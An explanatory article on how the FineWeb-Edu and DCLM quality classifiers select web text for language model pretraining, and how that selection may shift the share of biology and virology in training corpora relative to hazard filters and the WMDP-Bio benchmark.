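# Educational-quality classifiers and the share of biology and virology in language model training data

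## How web pages are chosen for training language models

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It acquires most of its knowledge during pretraining, the first and longest phase of its training, from a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Most of that text comes from the web, but much of the web is spam, menus and repetition, so developers filter it. They now do much of this filtering with quality classifiers, small models that score each page so that developers can keep the higher-scoring ones. The two best-known classifiers, both from 2024, are the educational classifier behind the FineWeb-Edu dataset and the classifier from the DataComp-LM (DCLM) project. Each removes roughly nine-tenths of the text it scores, and what a model can learn about any subject, including biology, depends on the text that remains.

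### From crawl to corpus

In pretraining, the model estimates how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next in a sequence. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the correct token more likely. Developers measure training corpora in tokens, and current ones contain trillions.

OpenAI and Anthropic crawl the web themselves, but few others have the resources to do so at scale (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024, *The FineWeb Datasets*). Many corpora therefore start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots running since 2007. For *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted the text of everything Common Crawl had gathered before 2023, which came to 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens.

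A raw web page is HTML code in which menus and notices surround the main text, so the first step is to extract that text. Common Crawl supplies text versions of its pages, but these retain much of the clutter. Li and colleagues extracted their own text from the raw pages and compared models trained on each version. Models trained on the new text scored more than 24 on CORE, an average over 22 test tasks, compared with 20.7 for those trained on Common Crawl's text.

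Rule-based cleaning comes next. Penedo and colleagues blocked a list of adult sites, kept only pages that a language detector recognised as English, and removed pages with too much repetition. They later added layout rules, which dropped a page if, for example, no more than 12% of its lines ended in punctuation or at least 67% of its lines were shorter than 30 characters. These rules don't refer to subject matter, but they are more likely to remove a product catalogue than an essay.

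The web also contains many duplicates, because of mirrors and templates. Penedo and colleagues treated documents that were at least 75% similar as copies and kept one from each group. Removing copies across the whole archive cut the corpus to 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved the models, although they had expected it to help. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that survived was worse than the nine-tenths they had removed, with more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Removing copies only within each snapshot left 20 trillion tokens and gave better models. A filter can therefore change a corpus in ways its designers did not intend.

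Only after all this does the quality classifier run. For FineWeb-Edu it made by far the deepest cut:

| Step in building FineWeb-Edu | Tokens remaining |
|---|---|
| Text extraction and basic rules | about 36 trillion |
| Removal of duplicates within each snapshot | 20 trillion |
| Further rules (the result is FineWeb) | 15 trillion |
| Educational classifier (the result is FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion |

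The classifier's keep rate, the fraction of text it retains, was thus about 9%. Li and colleagues kept the top 10% of documents by score, which left 3.8 trillion tokens. In *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) regard cuts this large as too aggressive for the main part of pretraining because they leave too little text for a long training run. Their combined filters keep about 10 of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens.

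Developers accept the loss because the models improve. They usually measure the improvement with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 school, university and professional subjects, including biology and virology. Random guessing scores about 25%. In experiments by Li and colleagues, changing only the details of the filter moved a 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score from 35% to 44%.

After filtering, developers combine the web text with code, mathematics and other sources in chosen proportions, and they can repeat whatever they value most. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the final mix for Llama 3 as roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. Meta also sorted web pages by topic and deliberately reduced categories that are overrepresented on the web, such as arts and entertainment. A quality classifier also changes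 the mix of topics, but nobody specifies the change in advance. The scores produce an implicit domain mixture, meaning a blend of topics and formats that nobody chose directly.

Pretraining ends with a short annealing stage, also called midtraining, on selected, higher-scoring text. Li and colleagues tightened their quality threshold for this stage and made mathematics 30% of the data. Text used this late can have a large effect, at least on small models. When Meta annealed its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the training sets of two mathematics tests, scores on one of them, GSM8k, rose by 24%, but the gain for the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible.

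### Good to learn from, or dangerous to know

A quality classifier estimates whether a page is good material to learn from, while a hazard filter removes text that may carry dangerous knowledge, regardless of how well it is written. A page can score high on both. For example, a clear lesson for biology students on why flu vaccines change from year to year would probably get a high rating from an educational classifier because it explains one thing well. It would also be full of infectious disease vocabulary, which a simple hazard filter looks for.

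O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a hazard filter that shows how this happens. Its first stage flags any document that contains two or more terms from a list that includes "pathogen". The stricter version of the filter removes every flagged document from the corpus. In the milder version, which they used only for the annealing stage, a second model reviews the flagged documents and returns those it judges harmless. The stricter version could easily remove the flu lesson while the milder one keeps it. O'Brien and colleagues applied the filter to DCLM text, so every web page it examined had already passed a quality classifier.

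Meta also filtered for safety and quality separately. Its safety filters removed websites with large amounts of personal information, adult content or material ranked as harmful under its own safety standards. These filters worked mainly on whole websites, so they were much less precise than a filter for one field of knowledge.

Dual-use biology is knowledge that serves medicine, public health or basic research but that someone could also misuse to cause harm. It includes much of virology. A public test of the most dangerous knowledge would reveal it, so researchers instead test biothreat proxy knowledge, which is close to what someone would need to make a biological weapon but safe enough to publish. The standard test is WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option multiple-choice questions on six topics, including dual-use virology. It is part of a larger collection of 4,157 questions that also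 covers chemistry and cybersecurity. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), experts wrote the questions about precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous information, and the developers removed anything sensitive or export-controlled. A high score therefore indicates that a model knows material related to hazardous information, but does not establish that it could help anyone build a weapon.

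### From reference text to educational scores

Developers were training models to recognise good text before they became interested in educational value. For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to find Common Crawl pages that resembled a set of trusted sources: Wikipedia, books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI then sampled the trusted sources more heavily, so GPT-3 went through Wikipedia 3.4 times during training but through less than half of the filtered Common Crawl text. OpenAI rated pages by their resemblance to text that people already valued, without considering how useful they were to a learner.

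That changed in 2023 with Microsoft's phi models. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued that most public code teaches little, because it depends on files elsewhere or does nothing of interest, and that a model would learn better from material like a good textbook. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples for their "educational value for a student whose goal is to learn basic coding concepts". They then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings and used it to cut 35 billion tokens of code to about 6 billion. A 350-million-parameter model trained on the unfiltered code levelled off at 12.19% on a programming test, even after about 200 billion tokens. The same model trained on the filtered code reached 17.68% in well under half as many training steps.

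*Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023), which introduced the successor model, phi-1.5, applied the approach to ordinary web text. A model trained on a filtered 15% of a public web dataset outperformed a model of similar size trained on all of it.

For Llama 3, Meta experimented with a classifier that identified pages of the sort Wikipedia would cite. For another classifier, Meta wrote down its quality requirements, had Llama 2 judge whether sample pages met them, and trained a smaller, faster model on those judgments. Meta did not release the corpus, so outsiders could not inspect the results. Researchers can now study the effects of such filtering because FineWeb-Edu and DCLM made it public in 2024. FineWeb-Edu's classifier was trained on Llama 3's ratings of how useful pages would be for teaching, and DCLM's was trained to identify pages that resemble instructions and popular explanations.

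### The filters in 2026

Both are still in wide use. EngGPT2, an Italian model with 16 billion parameters, shows how much of a model's training data can depend on one filter. Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues (2026), in *ENGGPT2*, report that FineWeb-Edu supplied 52%, 48% and 21% of the tokens in the three stages of the model's pretraining, or about 1.1 trillion of 2.5 trillion tokens overall. They relied on the cleaning done by the datasets' creators and added their own copyright filter. A later stage, which taught the model to handle long documents, used a collection that includes DCLM pages.

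Some developers apply one classifier to text that the other has already selected. In *IMU-1*, Grigorev (2026) trained a small model of the same name on DCLM text that he had scored again with the FineWeb-Edu classifier. He required an educational score above 2.75 (on a scale from 0 to 5) in the first stage of training and above 3.2 in the second. The Korean company Upstage trained its own scorer, modeled on FineWeb-Edu's, for Solar Open, a much larger model with 102 billion parameters. According to the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), Upstage tightened the filter during training from the top 50% of text by educational quality to the top 35%. It also sampled by topic so that important subjects would not disappear as the corpus shrank.

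Other projects use the finished datasets. The web text in *OPEN-1B* (2026), about 80% of a corpus of 450 billion tokens, comes from DCLM and FineWeb-Edu. *UltraBERT* (2026), which describes a model that analyses text rather than writing it, lists DCLM at 44.1% and FineWeb-Edu at 22.8% of 2 trillion training tokens. The FineWeb-Edu portion held only 195 billion distinct tokens, and the model went through them 2.33 times. Because of such repetition, exposure, the number of tokens on a subject that a model processes during training, counts repeats.

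The approach has also spread beyond English. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German version of the educational classifier, and *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that adapted versions of the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers did about equally well across twenty other languages. According to *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026), Common Crawl now distributes quality labels for its pages, taken from IBM's GneissWeb project.

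All this evidence comes from developers who publish their methods. The leading companies mostly keep theirs secret, so it is unknown how closely their filters resemble FineWeb-Edu's or DCLM's. Judging by Llama 3, at least some of them probably use similar ones.

### Share, exposure and hazard

A classifier can delete most of the text on a subject and still make the subject more prominent. Suppose that it keeps 10% of a corpus overall but 20% of the virology. Four-fifths of the virology text has gone, yet virology's share of what remains is twice what it was. The ratio of a topic's share after filtering to its share before is its enrichment factor, and it equals the topic's keep rate divided by the overall keep rate:

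enrichment factor = 20% / 10% = 2

If the developers train on the same number of tokens either way, the model's exposure to virology doubles as well.

The figures are invented, but the concern behind them is real. Developers judge their filters partly by MMLU, which tests knowledge of biology and has a virology section. A filter that does well by that measure might also keep more text containing the knowledge that WMDP-Bio tests. However, a classifier that gives high scores to pages explaining viruses to schoolchildren may well discard specialists' papers. Whether choosing text for capability also selects hazardous knowledge depends on exactly which text the two classifiers score highly.

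## How FineWeb-Edu scores educational value

Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate a sample of web pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in schools, then trained a much smaller model to predict those ratings. They built FineWeb-Edu from the FineWeb pages that this classifier scored 3 or higher.

They needed the small model because large ones are too expensive to run on a whole corpus. Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) estimated in *LittleLearner* that labeling FineWeb-Edu, which is less than a tenth the size of FineWeb, with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. The small classifier scored all of FineWeb in 6,000 H100 GPU-hours, at a tiny fraction of that cost.

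### The rubric

Penedo and colleagues picked 460,000 pages at random from a Common Crawl snapshot of early 2024. The rater was Llama-3-70B-Instruct, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 that Meta had trained to follow instructions. For each page, it received an extract and a prompt with five criteria, each worth one point. In paraphrase, a page earns:

1. one point if it has some basic information on an educational topic, even if advertisements or other irrelevant material surround it;
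2. a second point if it deals with matters relevant to education but doesn't fit educational standards closely, for example because it is superficial, badly organised or mixed with unrelated content;
3. a third point if it is suitable for teaching, coherent, and introduces key concepts from school curricula, even if it is incomplete or some of its concepts are too complex for grade school;
4. a fourth point if it is highly useful for teaching at grade-school level or below, like a textbook chapter with exercises, with clear writing, little irrelevant material and no concepts that are too advanced;
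5. a fifth point if it is outstanding for teaching at primary or grade school, with thorough, easily followed reasoning and nothing complex or off the subject.

Llama 3 then had to justify its total in up to 100 words and state the score. Penedo and colleagues tried several other formats before adopting this additive one from earlier work by Yuan and colleagues. The additive format lets a model work through the criteria one at a time, rather than fit the page into one of several categories as it must when giving a single overall rating.

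Although the score is a sum of points, the criteria work more like levels than items on a checklist. For example, the second criterion describes a page with faults. An excellent lesson wouldn't literally meet that description, but it needs that point to score 5.

The rubric favours subjects taught in schools but doesn't otherwise mention subject matter. It has no criterion for whether a page is true or whether the knowledge in it could be dangerous. Hugging Face, the company that released the FineWeb datasets, shows examples of pages that passed the filter in the sample rows of *fineweb edu*, the dataset's public page. A page about the Chinese pregnancy calendar, a traditional chart for predicting a baby's sex, scored 3.1. A page that presents a "magic" herb as a cure for drug-resistant gonorrhoea scored 2.9. A newspaper report on the discovery of the Higgs boson scored lower than both, at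 2.6. All three are in the dataset because scores are rounded to the nearest whole number before the cutoff applies.

### Why advanced pages can pass

Penedo and colleagues instructed Llama 3 to focus on what they describe as grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of research papers on arXiv.

This lowers the scores of advanced pages without excluding them. A page full of university-level concepts can't earn the fourth or fifth point, but it can earn the third, which explicitly allows concepts too complex for grade school. Its maximum score is therefore 3, which is also the minimum needed to pass the filter. Hugging Face describes keeping some high-level educational pages as an advantage of this threshold.

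Some advanced material clearly did pass, including a sample row with a score of 2.8 that is the abstract of an astronomy conference presentation on gamma-ray bursts. In *LittleLearner*, Li and colleagues wanted a corpus with nothing above Grade 5, the end of American elementary school, and had to filter FineWeb-Edu again in several stages to get it. They also trained a 5-billion-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu without the extra filtering. It could explain Schrödinger's cat, a thought experiment in quantum mechanics, and did about as well on science quiz questions above Grade 5 as on easier ones. The elementary-school corpus came to 88 billion tokens, but we can't use this figure to estimate how much of FineWeb-Edu is at that level, because the filters were deliberately strict and rejected about 65% of genuine elementary-school passages in a test.

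A comparison by Penedo and colleagues supports this. They measured how well models trained on each dataset predicted other kinds of text, using perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better). On a collection of academic papers, the FineWeb-Edu model had a perplexity of 10.2, against 12.2 for the FineWeb model. On general Common Crawl text, the FineWeb-Edu model did worse, at 18.3 against 14.5. FineWeb-Edu is thus closer to academic writing than FineWeb is, although textbook-like pages on scientific subjects, rather than research papers, could account for part of the difference.

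### An illustration with four pages

The pages in this table are imaginary. The scores come from applying the rubric by hand, not from Llama 3 or the classifier, and another reader might score a page one point higher or lower.

| Imaginary page | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| School lesson on what viruses are and how they differ from bacteria, with questions and answers | 5 | Clear, thorough and simple enough for the age group |
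| Health agency's influenza page, with symptoms, vaccination advice and links to clinics | 3 | Coherent and relevant to health lessons, but not structured as a lesson |
| University lecture notes on the main virus families and how biologists classify them | 3 | Similar to the opening of a textbook, but too advanced for the fourth point |
| Research abstract on how well a winter's flu vaccine matched the strains in circulation | 2 | Relevant to education, but assumes specialist knowledge and doesn't introduce the concepts |

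The filter would keep the first three pages and discard the abstract. Once a page passes, its score makes no further difference to the standard dataset, so the lecture notes would count for as much as the school lesson. A higher cutoff would separate them. In the second stage of training IMU-1, Grigorev required a score above 3.2, which would keep the lesson but drop a page that scored exactly 3.

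The influenza page could fall to 2 if clinic notices took up most of it, and so could the lecture notes if they were disconnected bullet points. A virology page can therefore pass or fail because of its presentation, even when the knowledge in it stays the same. The abstract isn't certain to fail, as the astronomy example shows.

### From ratings to a filter

To turn the ratings into a filter, Penedo and colleagues started with Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, an existing model that converts a text into an embedding. An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. They then used linear regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

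score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ to xₙ are the numbers in the embedding, w₁ to wₙ are the weights, and b is a constant. Training consisted of finding the weights and the constant that best reproduced Llama 3's ratings. It ran through 410,000 of the rated pages 20 times, and Penedo and colleagues used the other 50,000 to choose the best version. (Hugging Face's own web pages give slightly different totals, with 450,000 pages for training.)

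The embedding model stayed frozen, meaning that training didn't change it. The classifier can therefore use only the distinctions that the embeddings already contain. Embeddings carry a lot of information about a text's subject, so the classifier could learn which subjects usually score well and rely partly on that rather than on how well each page explains its subject.

The embedding model also processes at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, and the example code that Hugging Face published with the classifier cuts off anything beyond that. Documents in FineWeb-Edu can be as long as 159,000 tokens. If the full dataset was scored the same way, a long document's score reflects only its opening. A long set of lecture notes could pass because of a plain introduction, and the specialist material after it would enter the corpus too.

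The regression produces decimal scores, which Penedo and colleagues rounded to whole numbers before applying the threshold. The cutoff for unrounded scores is therefore about 2.5, and the lowest score listed for the dataset is 2.52.

Hugging Face chose a threshold of 3 after training small models on text filtered at different levels. According to its online report, *FineWeb*, higher thresholds improved results on tests of knowledge and reasoning but clearly worsened them on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations. A threshold of 3 gave the best results overall. Hugging Face also released a version with a threshold of 2, which contains 5.4 trillion tokens, compared with 1.3 trillion in the main one. The additional 4.1 trillion tokens come from pages that Hugging Face considered useful enough to publish but left out of its main dataset.

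### How well the classifier matches Llama 3

Penedo and colleagues report that the classifier achieved an F1 score of 82% at the threshold of 3. F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the pages the classifier kept that Llama 3 had also rated 3 or higher. Recall is the share of the pages Llama 3 rated 3 or higher that the classifier kept.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

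The classifier's F1 for identifying pages that Llama 3 rated 3 or higher is 68%, not 82%. This can be calculated from the model card, Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu classifier*. Its confusion matrix, a table, compares Llama 3's scores with the classifier's for 46,867 pages held back from training. Llama 3 rated 4,339 of these pages 3 or higher. The classifier kept 3,513 pages, including 2,679 of those 4,339, so its precision was 76% and its recall was 62%.

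F1 is 97% for the discarded pages, which are far more numerous and easier to recognise. The simple average of the two scores is 82.7%, so the published 82% is almost certainly the average over both classes (macro F1), although neither the paper nor the model card specifies this. The 68% for kept pages is more informative about what enters the corpus. Llama 3 had rated about a quarter of the pages that the classifier kept below 3, and the classifier discarded nearly four in ten of the pages that Llama 3 rated 3 or higher.

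Most of these errors occur close to the threshold, as the same matrix shows:

| Llama 3's rating | Pages | Share that the classifier kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,694 | 0% |
| 1 | 26,512 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 10,322 | 7% |
| 3 | 3,407 | 55% |
| 4 | 807 | 87% |
| 5 | 125 | 86% |

The classifier rejects almost every page that Llama 3 rated as worthless and keeps most of those it rated as very good. It keeps only slightly more than half of the pages rated 3. These include any advanced pages that Llama 3 rated as suitable, because the rubric caps advanced pages at 3. If university-level biology follows the general pattern, the classifier discards nearly half of the pages that Llama 3's ratings would have kept.

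Virology text may not follow the pattern, however. Hugging Face warns that the classifier may work less well on specialised or university-level text, because the rubric concerns schools, and that it might give high scores to text merely because it looks academic. The classifier could therefore discard good virology notes or keep poor ones. The matrix can't show whether it does, because it doesn't separate pages by subject or level.

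### Style and substance

These figures measure agreement with Llama 3, but Llama 3's ratings may be poor guides to educational value. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested whether changing only a page's style could raise its score. They had another language model, Qwen 2.5, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia articles, with instructions to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then ran the FineWeb-Edu classifier on both versions of each page.

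The average score rose only slightly, from 1.19 to 1.49 on a scale from 0 to 5, but this pushed many pages over the threshold. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz report that about 7% of the pages would change from rejected to accepted (their detailed results give 6%). In the model card's sample, the classifier kept only 7.5% of pages, so rewriting a whole corpus in this way could nearly double the amount that gets through.

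One example is a chatty review of tea with chocolate chips in it, which originally scored 0.52. Rewritten with a heading and an impersonal tone, it scored 2.76, enough to enter FineWeb-Edu. Rewriting a blog post that invited readers to write haiku raised its score from about zero to 1.79, still too low for inclusion. The score of a classroom activity on binary code, originally 4.17, barely changed.

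Some of this effect follows from the rubric, which includes organisation and clear writing among its criteria. A teacher might also prefer a tidy version of a messy page. But the tea review's score rose by more than two points even though the rewrite added nothing that a school would teach, so the classifier must be responding partly to form alone. When Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz repeated the test on 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject areas, the average score rose in every area. The figures are approximate because the automatic rewriting sometimes introduced errors.

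To test whether the fault lay in the small classifier or in the ratings it had learned from, three master's students each rated the same 100 pages using the same rubric. Their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1, a later version of the model that Hugging Face had used. This suggests that part of the problem starts with the large model. But the 100 pages came from those whose scores had changed most after rewriting, so they were unusually difficult, and the gap for ordinary pages is probably smaller.

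When Hugging Face built the original FineWeb, it deliberately avoided filters that compare text to Wikipedia or a similar standard, because they tend to remove writing in particular dialects. But the FineWeb-Edu classifier seems to have indirectly reintroduced a preference for Wikipedia's style. As a result, the same facts about a virus are probably more likely to be kept if they appear in an encyclopedia entry than in a forum discussion or a doctor's informal notes.

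### Classifiers trained on other models' ratings

Before settling on Llama 3, Hugging Face tried two Mistral models as raters. The larger one, Mixtral-8x22B, gave scores similar to Llama 3's, while the smaller Mixtral-8x7B gave higher scores and didn't fully follow the scale. Averaging the scores of all three models raised the ratings overall. A classifier trained on the averages produced a worse training set, and Hugging Face suspects this was because the classifier kept more low-quality pages.

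NVIDIA distributes the original classifier and two variants, whose ratings came from Mixtral and NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 model. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also tested the variants. All three classifiers use the same embedding model, and they gave the pages almost identical average scores before rewriting, between 1.17 and 1.19. Rewriting raised the variants' averages by about 0.4 points and the original classifier's by 0.3, so changing the rater did not remove the preference for Wikipedia's style. However, the original classifier performed worst at a threshold of 4, where it admitted about 1% of the rewritten pages.

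Developers have had to train new classifiers for other languages because the original was trained only on English text. For *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) translated the rubric and had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate 120,000 Portuguese pages. At the threshold of 3, their classifier reached an F1 of 0.77, while the original reached 0.48 on the same pages, with a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.50. If the original's scores are averages over both classes, they are about what a classifier would get by rejecting every page. Almeida and colleagues also trained a classifier for science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which lets developers select for subject and educational value independently.

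Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) extended educational scoring from web pages to a corpus of 3 trillion tokens from PDF files. This matters for specialist biology because researchers and universities publish many of their papers and course notes as PDFs.

FineWeb-Edu's single score combines the quality of a page with the age of its intended reader, so a mediocre school page and excellent university notes may both get a 3. A Romanian version separates the two. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) had Google's Gemma 3 label more than a million pages and trained one small model to predict educational value, topic, format and the reader's level of education, from preschool to postgraduate. With separate labels, a developer could keep the university notes and drop the school page, or do the opposite.

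## How DCLM scores resemblance to chosen examples

In *DataComp-LM*, Li and colleagues chose examples of good text, called a reference set, and trained a small model to tell them apart from ordinary web pages. They then kept the pages that looked most like the examples. Unlike Penedo and colleagues, they did not write a rubric for what a good page should contain. DCLM's classifier learns whatever distinguishes the examples from the rest of the web, including their subject matter.

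### The examples

Li and colleagues trained the classifier on 400,000 texts, half of them positive examples and half negative. They took 100,000 of the positive examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a public dataset of instructions and answers for training AI assistants. The dataset is synthetic, meaning that language models wrote it. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) describe DCLM's positive examples as mostly GPT-4 conversations, although half of the examples came from people.

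That half came from "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. Li and colleagues joined each question to its highest-scoring answer. They used only discussions with at least three comments, a question score of zero or higher, and a best answer that scored at least 5. Reddit's voters therefore did some of the selecting, and they tend to reward answers they find clear and convincing, which may not be correct.

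The negative examples were a random sample of web pages that had already passed rule-based cleaning, and a few were probably excellent. The classifier therefore learned to distinguish instructions and popular explanations from the average web page, rather than good writing from bad.

A classifier of this kind can easily learn the wrong differences. Li and colleagues extracted the text of the negative examples with a strict tool that removes most menus and notices, and they suspect that this helped, since leftover clutter would have made those examples easy to identify. When they tried Wikipedia as a reference set, they deleted the headings "See Also" and "References" for the same reason, since at least one of them appears in 90% of articles.

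### How the words add up

Li and colleagues built the classifier with fastText, a simple and fast program for sorting texts into categories. The classifier uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Adding the pairs raised the CORE score of a 7-billion-parameter model from 40.0 to 41.0, but lowered its average over all 53 of the project's tests from 22.1 to 21.4.

Like FineWeb-Edu's regression, the classifier adds up weighted evidence, here with one weight for each word or pair. In simplified form, it then converts the total z into a score between 0 and 1:

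score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A weight is positive if the word or pair is more typical of the positive examples and negative if it is more typical of ordinary web pages. The table shows how this works for two imaginary pages, one that answers a question about why infections cause fever and the other a shop's page for cold remedies. The weights are invented, and fastText's actual arithmetic is slightly more complicated.

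| Word or pair | Answer about infection | Shop page |
|---|---|---|
| "virus" | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| "because" | +0.6 | |
| "your body" | +0.8 | |
| "this means" | +0.9 | |
| "free shipping" | | −1.2 |
| "our products" | | −0.9 |
| Total (z) | 2.5 | −1.9 |
| Score | 0.92 | 0.13 |

Both pages mention viruses, but the word has little effect on their scores. Without it, the answer about infection would still score 0.91. It scores well because it addresses the reader and gives reasons, as answers on ELI5 do, and an equally clear answer about tides or mortgages would score just as well. Such a classifier can raise biology's share of the training data simply because people often write about biology to explain something.

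Subject matter can also affect the score directly. If illness is a more common topic on ELI5 than on the web as a whole, "virus" will get a higher weight, which will raise the score of every page containing the word, including the shop's. The classifier doesn't distinguish words that mark a style from those that mark a subject. It also doesn't evaluate arguments, so a false account of how an infection spreads could score as well as a true one.

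Li and colleagues set the threshold as a percentile and kept the top 10% of pages, so whether the answer about infection is kept depends on how many other pages score above 0.92. For the annealing stage, they kept only the top 7%.

### Common in the examples, rare on the web

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, worked out what such a classifier rewards. Suppose that it is as accurate as possible and has seen equal numbers of positive and negative examples. Its score for a text x is then

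s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x))

where p_ref(x) is the probability of that text in the reference set and p_web(x) is its probability in the web crawl. The ranking of pages depends only on the ratio of the two. A page scores well if it is likely in the reference set and unlikely in the crawl, so being typical of the reference set isn't enough.

To predict which subjects a filter will favour, one has to know the composition of both the reference set and the crawl. Suppose a classifier scored pages by topic alone. Infectious disease makes up 1% of its reference set and 0.5% of the crawl, while celebrity news makes up 2% of the reference set and 6% of the crawl. The ratios are 2 and 1/3, which give scores of 0.67 and 0.25. Pages on infectious disease would score much higher, even though the reference set contains twice as much celebrity news.

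The experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues fit this account. They trained models with 350 million parameters on web text chosen with several reference sets, including OpenHermes combined with ELI5. Stricter selection generally improved the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. With most reference sets, though, the strictest selections made the models worse at predicting the text of the reference set, because the filter favoured text resembling the part of the set least like the web over text resembling the rest. With a reference set of mathematical pages, however, very strict selection lowered the ARC-Easy score, probably because the remaining text was too specialised.

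### The alternatives

Before settling on OpenHermes and ELI5, Li and colleagues tried three reference sets that were more conventional. One was Wikipedia, and another was OpenWebText2, a public counterpart to the Reddit-linked pages that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The third combined these two with books to approximate GPT-3's whole reference set. Each row of the table below describes a 7-billion-parameter model.

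| Reference set | Share of pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| No classifier | 100% | 38.3 | 25.4 |

The bottom row comes from a separate experiment in the same paper, apparently with the same training settings. If so, all three conventional reference sets gave a lower CORE score than using no classifier. The MMLU scores are less informative because most of these models barely beat random guessing. With a higher learning rate, which makes the model change faster during training, the effect on MMLU was much clearer, and the chosen filter raised the score from 25.5 to 38.3.

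Li and colleagues also compared different kinds of filter, using models with 1.4 billion parameters. Without a quality filter, the CORE score was 27.5. Keeping pages from the websites that other sites link to most lowered it to 26.1. A linear classifier on embeddings, like FineWeb-Edu's but trained on a reference set instead of ratings, scored 27.2. Asking a language model whether each page was suitable for training gave 28.6, and fastText gave 30.2. The language model's criteria included whether the page was free from harmful content. The fastText classifier has no such criterion, so any effect it has on hazardous text is a by-product of the examples it learned from.

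Li and colleagues then checked whether the best filter was also the one that best matched human judgment. Sixteen AI students and professors rated 499 random pages as good or bad for training, with three people rating each page. The researchers calculated how often each filter would score a randomly chosen good page above a randomly chosen bad one. The figure was about 82% for the filter that asked a language model, but only about 73% for both the best and the worst of the fastText classifiers. Yet the best fastText classifiers produced clearly better models. The raters agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so their judgments were a rough standard. Still, DCLM's idea of quality, which Li and colleagues adopted because it raised test scores, isn't the one that educated readers would apply.

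DCLM's classifier isn't clearly better than FineWeb-Edu's. When Li and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 280 billion tokens of each dataset, the model trained on DCLM scored 50.8 on MMLU and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3. But the datasets differ in text extraction and deduplication as well as in their classifiers. Wettig and colleagues applied both classifiers to the same pool of pages and trained 1-billion-parameter models on the results. The model trained on DCLM's selection averaged 55.1 over nine tests, compared with 54.2 for FineWeb-Edu's, but scored slightly lower on MMLU, at 33.4 compared with 34.3.

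DCLM's use of only web pages in its main dataset also affects specialist subjects. Developers often add Wikipedia, books, arXiv papers and other curated sources to their web text. Li and colleagues found that making such sources a third of the mix improved corpora with weaker filtering but lowered DCLM's CORE score from 31.1 to 29.9, so they left them out. A research paper can therefore enter the dataset only if Common Crawl captured it and the classifier ranked it highly. Li and colleagues didn't test a biomedical collection, which might have improved the model's knowledge of biology.

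### What older filters did to research and medical text

Two studies of filters from the GPT-3 period show how much the effect on biomedical text can vary. The studies test the principle, but their figures don't describe FineWeb-Edu or DCLM.

Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, used a fastText classifier to find pages resembling OpenWebText2. The filter randomly let some low-scoring pages through. By adjusting the filter, Gao made versions that discarded between 41% and 93% of pages, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of text from each. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tests rose at first and then fell. Accuracy fell especially suddenly on PubmedQA, a test of questions about biomedical research.

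To find out why, Gao trained another classifier to distinguish abstracts in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, from pages in OpenWebText. The share of text resembling PubMed abstracts held roughly steady under mild filtering, then dropped as the filter became stricter, slightly before the main fall in PubmedQA scores. A filter that favoured good writing of every kind should have increased that share by removing junk. Gao concluded that the filter was discarding kinds of text that were rare in its reference set, whatever their quality.

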